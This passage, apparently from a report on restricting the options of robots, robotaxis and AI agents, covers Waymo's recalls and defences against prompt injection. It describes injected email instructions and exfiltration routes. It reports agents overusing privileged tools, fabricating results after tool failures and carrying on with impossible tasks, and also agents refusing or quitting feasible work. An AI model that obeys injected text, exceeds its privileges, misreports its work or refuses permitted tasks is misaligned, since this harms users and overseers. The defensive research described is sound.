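Events that are merely rare are easier to deal with. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies labels that never appeared in the data. Its method adds a "joker" to the set to stand for all unseen labels. The method draws on the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance of seeing something new is roughly the share of past observations whose label appeared exactly once. If 20 of the delivery robot's 400 calibration scenarios each involved a kind of obstruction that appeared only once, about 5% of new scenarios should involve a kind it has never seen. The designer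 can therefore estimate how often unlisted events will happen, which the loading-bay calculation didn't allow. But the estimate works only while events in the building keep arising in the same way.

### Whether language models choose "none of these"

A "none of these options" entry is useful only if the language model scores it high enough when the listed options are all wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested this by removing the correct answer from multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no option was valid and warned them that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. The models still chose a wrong option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time.

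Question difficulty does not fully explain this. On questions each model had answered correctly every time before the removal, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, but the prompt's wording mattered more. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty and 9.1% when it also said the list might have no valid option.

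Language models choose "none of the above" less reliably when the wrong options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models correctly chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the wrong options were random, but only 7% to 37% of the time on a dataset of human-rights cases with more plausible wrong options. The options in KnowNo's lists are closer to the plausible ones, because KnowNo prompts the language model for likely next steps.

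### Robots that correct or extend their lists

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and chooses among them, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do.

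One test gave a real robot arm 20 ambiguous instructions to put a cup in one of two bins. An earlier system without calibration succeeded 10 times, did the wrong thing 8 times and asked for unnecessary help twice. The new system succeeded 13 times, did the wrong thing twice, and correctly asked for help 5 times when it had no suitable movement. After training on people's corrections, it succeeded 16 times, but it did the wrong thing the other 4 times and never asked for help with a movement. The sample is small, but training a robot to be more capable may also make it less likely to ask for help when it has no suitable movement.

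Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct. If the world model can't represent a truck, no description will mention one.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studies robots that produce movements directly, without a list of steps. In failed attempts, a conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty triggered a request for help at 12% of steps. A small network trained on step-by-step human labels triggered one at 47%, with few false alarms in successful attempts. A similar network trained only on whether whole attempts succeeded triggered one at about 11%, so the improvement probably came from the step-by-step labels, which people can provide only for failures they have seen.

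A robot can also try to fill in its model itself. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes missing facts, such as where an object is or what a button does, and the robot plans actions to check them. One robot guessed that a microwave button added 10 seconds, saw that it added 5, and corrected its plan to reach 40 seconds. In simulation, planners that couldn't extend their models failed consistently. The method also improved success on five tasks in a real home, though the researchers retried failed movements and reset the scene after some errors.

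However, the instruction must name the missing concept, so a request to deliver samples wouldn't lead the robot to propose a truck. The robot also assumes that every task is possible. Like the "explore" action that Halpern and colleagues describe, this approach could undo a deliberate omission.

### The cost of asking and the risk of a poor list

In the kitchen tests, KnowNo asked for help in 67 of every 100 trials and produced 25 more correct plans than a robot that never asked, or nearly three requests for each extra correct plan. The sorting arm needed someone nearby in 92% of trials, and that person might have sorted the food faster by hand. Requests are harder to manage when many robots ask at once, as in a fleet of robotaxis.

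*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, which reduces the number of requests. Other planners may be too cautious. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) presents one that can ask for clarification or reject an instruction. It correctly planned 42.62% of feasible multi-step instructions, compared with 80.33% for the best alternative. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) proposes preparing fallback destinations in advance for when a robot can't wait for an answer.

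A person may also approve a bad option. KnowNo relies on the person to stop the robot if the right option is missing. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly and does nothing to make its questions easy. The threshold can also remove "not listed" before the person sees the options, so in the example with two possible labs, the person would be offered only chemistry and biology. Ren and colleagues suggest turning the options into a natural question, such as whether the person likes peanut butter, but that question gives the person no obvious way to reply that the jar is leaking.

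People can do worse with a short list than without one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines systems that require people to choose from a conformal set. It finds a trade-off between accuracy and harm, because these systems can improve average accuracy and still cause mistakes that people would not have made alone. A robot could reduce this risk by including "none of these" in every question, whatever that option's score. This would add no questions, because the robot has already decided to ask.

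It would not help when the robot fails to notice a problem. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) notes that robots can't detect some of their own misunderstandings and recognition errors, so they never ask about them. The paper proposes a button people can press to make the robot replan. In the example with the truck, someone in the corridor would have to press it.

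## Waymo robotaxis in a blackout and at closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. When the software is uncertain, a car can request advice from remote staff, but someone has to be free to answer. On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of the cars to request help at the same time.

### Seven thousand dark signals

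The blackout affected nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went out along major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so this event was not outside their model, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a staff member has to confirm the software's choice before the car goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

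In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith describes robotaxis that appeared to have stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, some blocking other robotaxis. Police were already directing traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department had advised residents to stay home. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

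### Why smaller outages gave no warning

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or staff, but an invented example shows how a backlog like this can form. If ten people answer requests and each request takes two minutes on average, together they can handle five a minute.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Cars waiting for an answer | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | Almost none | Almost none |
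| Small outage | 4 | 1 or 2 | 25 seconds |
| City-wide outage, after one hour | 8 | 180 | 36 minutes |

In the small outage, staff are busy 80% of the time and still keep up. In the city-wide outage, three more requests arrive each minute than staff can answer, so the queue grows by 180 in an hour. Doubling the requests makes the wait almost 90 times as long. A company that had seen only small outages would have had good reason to think its fallback worked.

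The size of the fleet limits the queue, since a waiting car doesn't send another request. But a stopped car can trap the cars behind it, and answering their requests doesn't help until the first car moves. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and argues that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also speculates that the outage may have cut the cars' wireless links, or that the cars may have rejected everything the staff suggested, but Waymo's explanation suggests that the backlog was the cause.

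The same problem affects the earlier calculation about the delivery robot, in which a fallback cut the cost of being stuck from 500 to 50. If 100 such robots each get stuck one day in 200, independently of one another, someone has to rescue a robot about every other day. If a power cut instead strands all 100 together once every 200 days, the average number of rescues is the same, but one person has to fetch 100 loads of laboratory samples in a day. Most rescues will come too late, so the cost per robot rises back toward 500. Calibrating each robot's requests for help, as KnowNo does, controls how often a robot asks but not how many robots ask at the same time.

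### What a car does while it waits

In a December 23 post, Waymo said it was already rolling out a software update that gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

If the update works, fewer cars will ask for help in a blackout, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added as a precaution. The effect on safety depends on how often staff corrected the cars, and the post doesn't include that figure. If staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice, the checks mainly caused delays, but if they corrected one choice in 50, cars that no longer ask will make those mistakes.

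The update also applies only to power cuts. Another event could cause a surge of requests, and the cars would again need something safe to do while they waited. Smith focuses on what the cars do during that wait. The industry standard for levels of automated driving uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip, and Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits for help would qualify as level 4, which needs no human to take over. A car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3, where the system may rely on a person.

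Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had also called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff, and wanted regulators and local officials involved as well as the companies. Smith argues that police and fire crews in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidizing robotaxis by doing extra work when the cars get in the way.

### Thirteen entries in spring, eleven in autumn

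The blackout showed the limits of asking for help. In 2026, Waymo had to use a cruder safeguard, keeping its cars off a whole class of road. Waymo reported the first cases to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It reported the autumn cases in a separate filing, and Wilkins (2026) gives the main figures from that filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

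| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Robotaxis drive past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews these cases and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| May 18 | Seven robotaxis drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
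| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars and resumes freeway trips on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed freeway lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| November 9 | Three robotaxis enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |

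The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the November recall covered 4,488. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the November figure to be the entire fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents. In one, three robotaxis entered a construction closure on Route 101 (on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In the other, a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California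 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The three entries on November 9 show that the update three days earlier was not enough. They don't show that it made the cars worse. The earlier rate of eight entries in 37 days would average 0.65 in three days, but the entries come in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make the next driver more likely to misread it, cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, much as they all requested help in the same blackout.

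The June remedy partly addressed this. Waymo changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones, which could keep a whole group of cars away from a closure. It also made more remote assistance available for any car that entered one. Those cars again depend on staff, although helping seven cars in a day is far less work than handling a blackout.

### Recognizing a closure and acting on it

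In the spring filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries into closed lanes to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or did both. Software that ranks construction zones below other hazards must represent them in some form, so the filing points to causes other than a missing category for closed lanes. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one.

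Wilkins quotes a similar description of the autumn defect, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests that the June changes addressed the right kind of problem but did not fully fix it. The description doesn't show whether the main weakness was recognition or priority.

A recall for flooded roads more clearly separates detecting a hazard from responding to it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The car's model included the flood, and stopping was presumably among its possible actions, but detecting the flood did not lead the car to stop. Uber's category for unknown objects had a similar weakness.

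Waymo also restricted where and when its cars could drive as an interim remedy for floods. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps by April 20, while it was still developing a permanent fix.

### Taking freeways out of the permitted area

Waymo removed freeways from its operational design domain after its cars had failed to handle part of freeway driving, whereas Uber set the limits on its test cars in Tempe before they drove there. Adding a restriction later has an advantage over setting it in advance, because the designer can use evidence from the failures. Waymo had a count of entries into closed lanes and knew roughly what was going wrong, while the designer of the delivery robot had to guess how often the robot would misuse the loading-bay door.

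The restriction also works whatever the cause, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software still misreads cones. The case for the restriction is strong under the earlier condition for leaving out an option, *pH* > *qC*. A crash at freeway speed among construction workers could do enormous harm (*H*), while the harm from lacking the option (*C*) is usually a slower trip, because most journeys have another route.

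However, that other route has its own risks. In a hypothetical example, a route on city streets is 20% longer than the freeway route and has three times as many crashes per mile, so a diverted trip is 3.6 times as likely to involve a crash. If the average freeway crash does four times as much harm as a street crash, the diverted trip has 90% of the freeway trip's expected harm. If it does only three times as much, the diverted trip is more dangerous. Avoiding closed lanes makes the trip safer only if it removes more risk than any the streets add.

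Leaving freeways out also does nothing about failures that happen on those streets:

- **School buses.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations in a new federal inquiry came after that, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).
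- **Police directing traffic.** Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at an intersection. The car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on November 6.
- **Children near schools.** Two federal agencies are investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

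Cones also close lanes on city streets. The freeway ban doesn't make a mistake there any less likely, though the car will usually be moving more slowly when it makes one.

The ban also makes it harder to find out whether a fix works. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV's order applies to Waymo's driverless-testing permit as well as its taxi-service permit, so Waymo can't test on California's freeways whether its driverless cars now avoid closures. It can still use simulations, closed courses and recorded trips, but whatever checks it made on its June update didn't prevent the problems at the November closures. Rivers reported that, as of November 30, Waymo had no permanent remedy for closed freeway lanes.

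### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo told reporters that the recalls were "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology, and that its data show it is making roads safer. It said it was working with California officials to resume freeway trips. According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The company says it compares its cars with statistically similar human benchmarks.

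This kind of comparison is between the robotaxis' rate of crashes per mile, counting only those above some level of severity, and an estimated rate for human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one. That is a 95% reduction, but a single crash is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to between five and six crashes, so the true reduction could be as low as 72%, which would still be a large improvement.

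Comparing robotaxis with human drivers adds more uncertainty. Human drivers don't report every crash, and they drive on different roads and in different weather, so analysts have to adjust the human figures first. The robotaxis' record also combines miles driven under different software versions, and results from an old version may not predict well how the next one will perform.

For closed lanes, the bigger limitation is that a crash rate counts only crashes. The eleven autumn entries caused none, so they don't affect the rate. If one of those cars had hit a construction crew, it might have added only one serious crash to the total, however many people it injured. So Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on average and still be too dangerous to drive near freeway construction.

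## Language-model agents with a restricted set of tools

The developer of a language-model agent can remove an option by deleting a tool from a list, much as Waymo removed freeways from the area where its cars may drive. A language model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The tool list is the agent's action set, so removing a tool works much like an action mask.

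### Instructions hidden in an email

The user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of any email the agent opens all reach the model as text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them.

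Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarize a message about the budget, and the message contains a line telling the agent to forward the whole thread to an outside address. If the agent has a forwarding tool, the model may treat that line as part of its task and write the request. If it has only tools for searching and reading, the model may still try to follow the line and write a forwarding request, so the software also has to refuse calls to tools the agent hasn't been given. With that check in place, the software blocks the forwarding however the attacker words the line, even if the model doesn't recognize the attack.

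Models often fail to spot injected instructions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3 with real tools for managing cloud servers, databases and personal data, and with no added defense. Carefully written injections succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. The success rate was 79% against agents that drew up a full plan before starting and 91% against agents that decided step by step.

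### Showing a tool only when the task needs it

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) applies this rule to tool lists with a method called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts that must hold before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk level, and the authorization it requires. Searching and reading are low risk, reversible changes such as moving a file are medium risk, and sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high risk.

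Before each step, the software works out what to show the model:

1. It finds the lowest-scoring chain of tools that leads from the present facts to the user's goal.
2. It takes the tools on that chain that could run now.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If that leaves nothing, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could obtain the authorization, such as one that confirms the recipient. If there is no such tool, it shows nothing risky and reports that it needs outside help.

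If the task is "summarize Dana's budget email", the chain of tools is search, read and summarize, and the agent is never shown the sending tool. If the task is "reply to Dana's email and send it", the agent is shown the sending tool only after a trusted step has recorded that the recipient is confirmed.

The score in step 1 is

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The risk penalty λ sets how many extra steps the software will accept to avoid a dangerous tool. Suppose one chain reaches the goal in a single high-risk step and another takes four low-risk steps. They score 1 + 4λ and 4, so the software takes the safe chain when λ is above 0.75.

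Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. To test the worst case, they replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction it had the tool for.

| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Injections that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
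| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those next on the shortest chain to the goal | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Showing the agent only the ten best-matching tools hid 90% of the library but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. Whether hiding tools prevents an attack depends on which tools are hidden, not how many.

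In these tests, λ affected task success but not safety, although the paper describes it as trading one against the other. Step 3 removes unauthorized tools whatever λ is, so injections failed at every setting. With a low λ, the software chose a short chain through a dangerous tool, step 3 removed that tool, and the agent got stuck. With λ at 1 or above, the agent took an authorized route that required more steps and finished every task.

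Iyer and Suresh Babu then ran seven real models: Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, and three of Amazon's Nova models. For every model, injections led to a high-risk call in exactly 25% of trials with the shortest-chain filter and in none with risk-aware gating. Since 25% is also the share of test tasks with a dangerous shortcut, every model called the dangerous tool whenever it could see it. The setup made the models pick a tool where the provider's interface allowed this, so the figure is poor evidence of how often they would have refused. Both methods completed all the tasks that needed authorization, though gating used about 17% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

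The guarantee depends on who can record an authorization. When the researchers let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Gating also offers no protection once a tool is properly authorized, so a hidden instruction could still add a line to the reply that the user asked for. And if a contract labels a dangerous tool as low risk, the software will show that tool. The researchers wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they say the most important gap is the lack of testing on independent benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

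Building the tool list separately for each task eases the earlier trade-off, *pH* > *qC*, because it lowers *q*, the chance that the agent will need a missing tool. If a developer permanently removes the tool for sending email, every request to send an email fails. When software instead removes the tool only for tasks that don't call for it, *q* falls to the rate at which the software misjudges the task.

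### Choosing tools in advance or checking each call

AgentDojo contains 97 tasks involving email, Slack messaging, travel bookings and banking, along with 629 cases that pair a task with an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tested defenses on it, including a tool filter. Before reading any outside material, the model picks the tools it expects to need, and the software withholds the rest. The filter works well when the task only requires reading and the attack requires sending or paying.

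The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, as when the user asks it to carry out a to-do list it hasn't opened yet. It also fails when the task's own tools are enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of the cases. This second weakness could account for most of the attacks that got through. If injections succeeded about half the time in those cases and never in the others, the overall rate would be about 8%, close to the measured 7.5%.

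*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments of each tool call as well as the choice of tool. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account. A language model therefore proposes adding permissions to read mail and post to Slack, then limits the Slack permission to the user's own address. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the forwarding call, so the software blocks it and returns an error that explains why.

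Progent automatically applies updates that narrow an agent's permissions, but requires approval for updates that widen them. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval. A formal solver determines whether each update widens the permissions, so a prompt injection can't widen them unnoticed. In the main tests, however, the researchers approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low rate of successful attacks depended on the language model not proposing harmful permissions. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded.

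| Defense | Models | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter, on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 48% or 58%, in different tests | 7.5% | 56% under attack, against 50% without the filter |
| Progent, on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent, on AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | Unchanged or slightly lower |
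| Risk-aware gating, on its own benchmark | Seven models | 25%, with the shortest-chain filter | 0% | 100% of tasks needing authorization, with or without gating |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks differ and Shi and colleagues dropped two of AgentDojo's attack goals as unrealistic. They also ran the tool filter and found that it stopped fewer attacks than Progent and left more tasks unfinished, because it can only allow or block a tool entirely. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of these attacks without a defense, so a defense adds less on newer models facing the same attacks. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that harder attacks would restore much of that benefit.

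Gating and the tool filter make a dangerous tool absent, while Progent leaves it visible and blocks the call. An agent whose call is blocked at least learns that something has gone wrong, and can carry on with the rest of its task.

### Picking a stronger tool than the task needs

Developers could instead leave every tool on the list and trust the agent to choose less powerful tools when they are enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three that are more powerful, and any of the six can do the job alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and skip validation. The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection.

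Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made this much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't stop it from overusing powerful tools. In one small Qwen model, this training cut the harmfulness score from 41.9 to 6.7, but overuse rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because an action like changing an employee's manager doesn't look harmful. Training models directly to choose less powerful tools worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's overuse to 27%.

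Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried an easier remedy in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

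| What the model was given | Powerful tool used too early | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The notes alone mostly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. When asked to publish an article, this model originally tried one ordinary tool, got an error and used a powerful tool. With the notes, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and used the same powerful tool. With the notes and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Notes of the same length about response times didn't help any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered, not just their length.

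Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool at some point in 39% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool, but it finished only 20% of the tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the failure and stopped.

### When the needed tool is missing

A restricted list also fails people when their task needs a tool that isn't on it. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that three strong models had all completed, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked a sample and found that over 94% were impossible. The prompt made the test easier by telling each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply with a stop signal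 if it wasn't.

The nine models carried on with impossible tasks in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases. On long customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, one model carried on 99.1% of the time. Being good at the original tasks did not prevent this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of them than any other model but still carried on with over half of the impossible ones. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

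Some models make up the tool they lack. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked small open models questions that only a particular tool could answer, such as the current time in a named village. With no tools available, the models invented one, often along with its output, in 4% to 96% of cases. When given a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, they misused it or invented a better one in 36% to 100% of cases, and every model did worse than with no tools. This is a concern for safety restrictions, which usually remove a few dangerous tools and leave the rest. However, the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave better.

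The two studies had different results on whether reasoning helps. Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason before using tools, and its rate of inventing tools rose from 35% to 90%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41%. Cheng and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode made it better at noticing impossible tasks. The results may differ because the models were reasoning about different things. Cheng and colleagues asked in the prompt whether the task could be done, while Yin and colleagues trained their model with rewards for getting it done.

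*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether agents attempt tasks they should decline and whether they refuse tasks they should do, since an agent that refuses too readily isn't useful. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should do and a nearly identical one it should decline, sometimes because a tool is missing and sometimes for other reasons, such as conflicting instructions. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Some agents objected only after doing damage, such as cancelling a flight and then discovering that they couldn't book the replacement.

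False reports are harder to catch. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines agents that assert values their tools never returned. Its benchmark scores whether a model truthfully reports what happened after a correctly made tool call. The paper points out that earlier benchmarks mostly score whether the agent completed the task, so an honest report of failure scores no higher than an invented wrong answer.

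A fallback tool normally makes a missing option tolerable, but it can also hide the fact that the option is missing. Saxton (2026), in *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, describes setting up a two-week trial of a new search tool on a home system of agents. The new tool worked when called directly, but nobody had added it to the agents' list of permitted tools. The agents were instructed to fall back on the old tool, so the trial would have compared the old tool with itself. The results would have looked fine, and only one line in each transcript would have shown that the new tool had been refused. Saxton found the mistake on the first day by running a job exactly as the agents would run it.

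### Why the model still knows about the action

Deleting "send email" from a language model's tool list removes the action from the agent's action set but not from its ontology. The model learned from its training text what sending an email is and what it achieves, and the tool list is only a few lines in its prompt. This is why a model can write a call to a tool that nobody offered. The delivery robot, by contrast, can't evaluate routes through the loading-bay door once a designer erases the door from its map.

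After a tool is removed, an agent may still reach the same result with the tools it has left. For example, an email agent that can create calendar events could leak a budget thread by inviting an attacker's address to a meeting and pasting the thread into the description. A tool that runs code gives the agent many more ways to do this, and only limits on file and network access can block them. A developer therefore has to consider which outcomes the remaining tools can produce together, as well as which tools to remove.

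But the model's remaining concept of the missing action is useful when the restriction gets in the way of a legitimate task. A language model without a sending tool can tell the user that the reply is ready and that they will have to send it, whereas the robot can't tell anyone that it needs a door it has no record of. However, the missing-tool tests show that models often don't tell the user.

Developers can also try to remove the knowledge itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models lacked the filtered knowledge and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach it to them afterwards, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could use the missing information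 when it was in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up. Filtering is therefore close to the opposite of removing a tool, which takes away a means of acting but leaves the knowledge. It would also be a poor fit for the email agent, which has to understand what sending an email means in order to handle email at all.

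## Coding agents in a sandbox

A coding agent usually has a shell, which runs typed commands and can do almost anything the user can, so removing its other tools does little to restrict it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on a developer's computer, where it edits files, runs tests and installs packages. Anthropic therefore offers a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach, whatever command the model writes.

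### Files, network destinations and credentials

Anthropic's documentation lists what a sandboxed command can reach by default. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and on any program it starts.

| Resource | Default access |
|---|---|
| Changing files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Reading files | Most of the computer, including files that hold credentials |
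| Network | No destinations until the user, a rule or an automatic check approves them |
| Credentials | Any the command can read, unless the user lists them for protection |

A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list. The user can also have a password or access token replaced with a placeholder. The proxy then inserts the real value into requests to approved destinations, so the command can use the credential without having access to it.

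*Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the sandbox, explains why file limits and network limits depend on each other. If a prompt injection hijacked an agent that had no network limits, the agent could read the developer's login keys and send them to a stranger. Without file limits, a hijacked agent could tamper with other software on the computer to regain network access.

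The sandbox blocks most of these options but does not hide them. The model can write a command to contact a website, but the command fails, and the error message includes the refused destination. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, comes closer to leaving options out. It runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has shared, so the user's other files do not appear there.

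The sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's separate tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead.

### What the 93% and 84% figures measure

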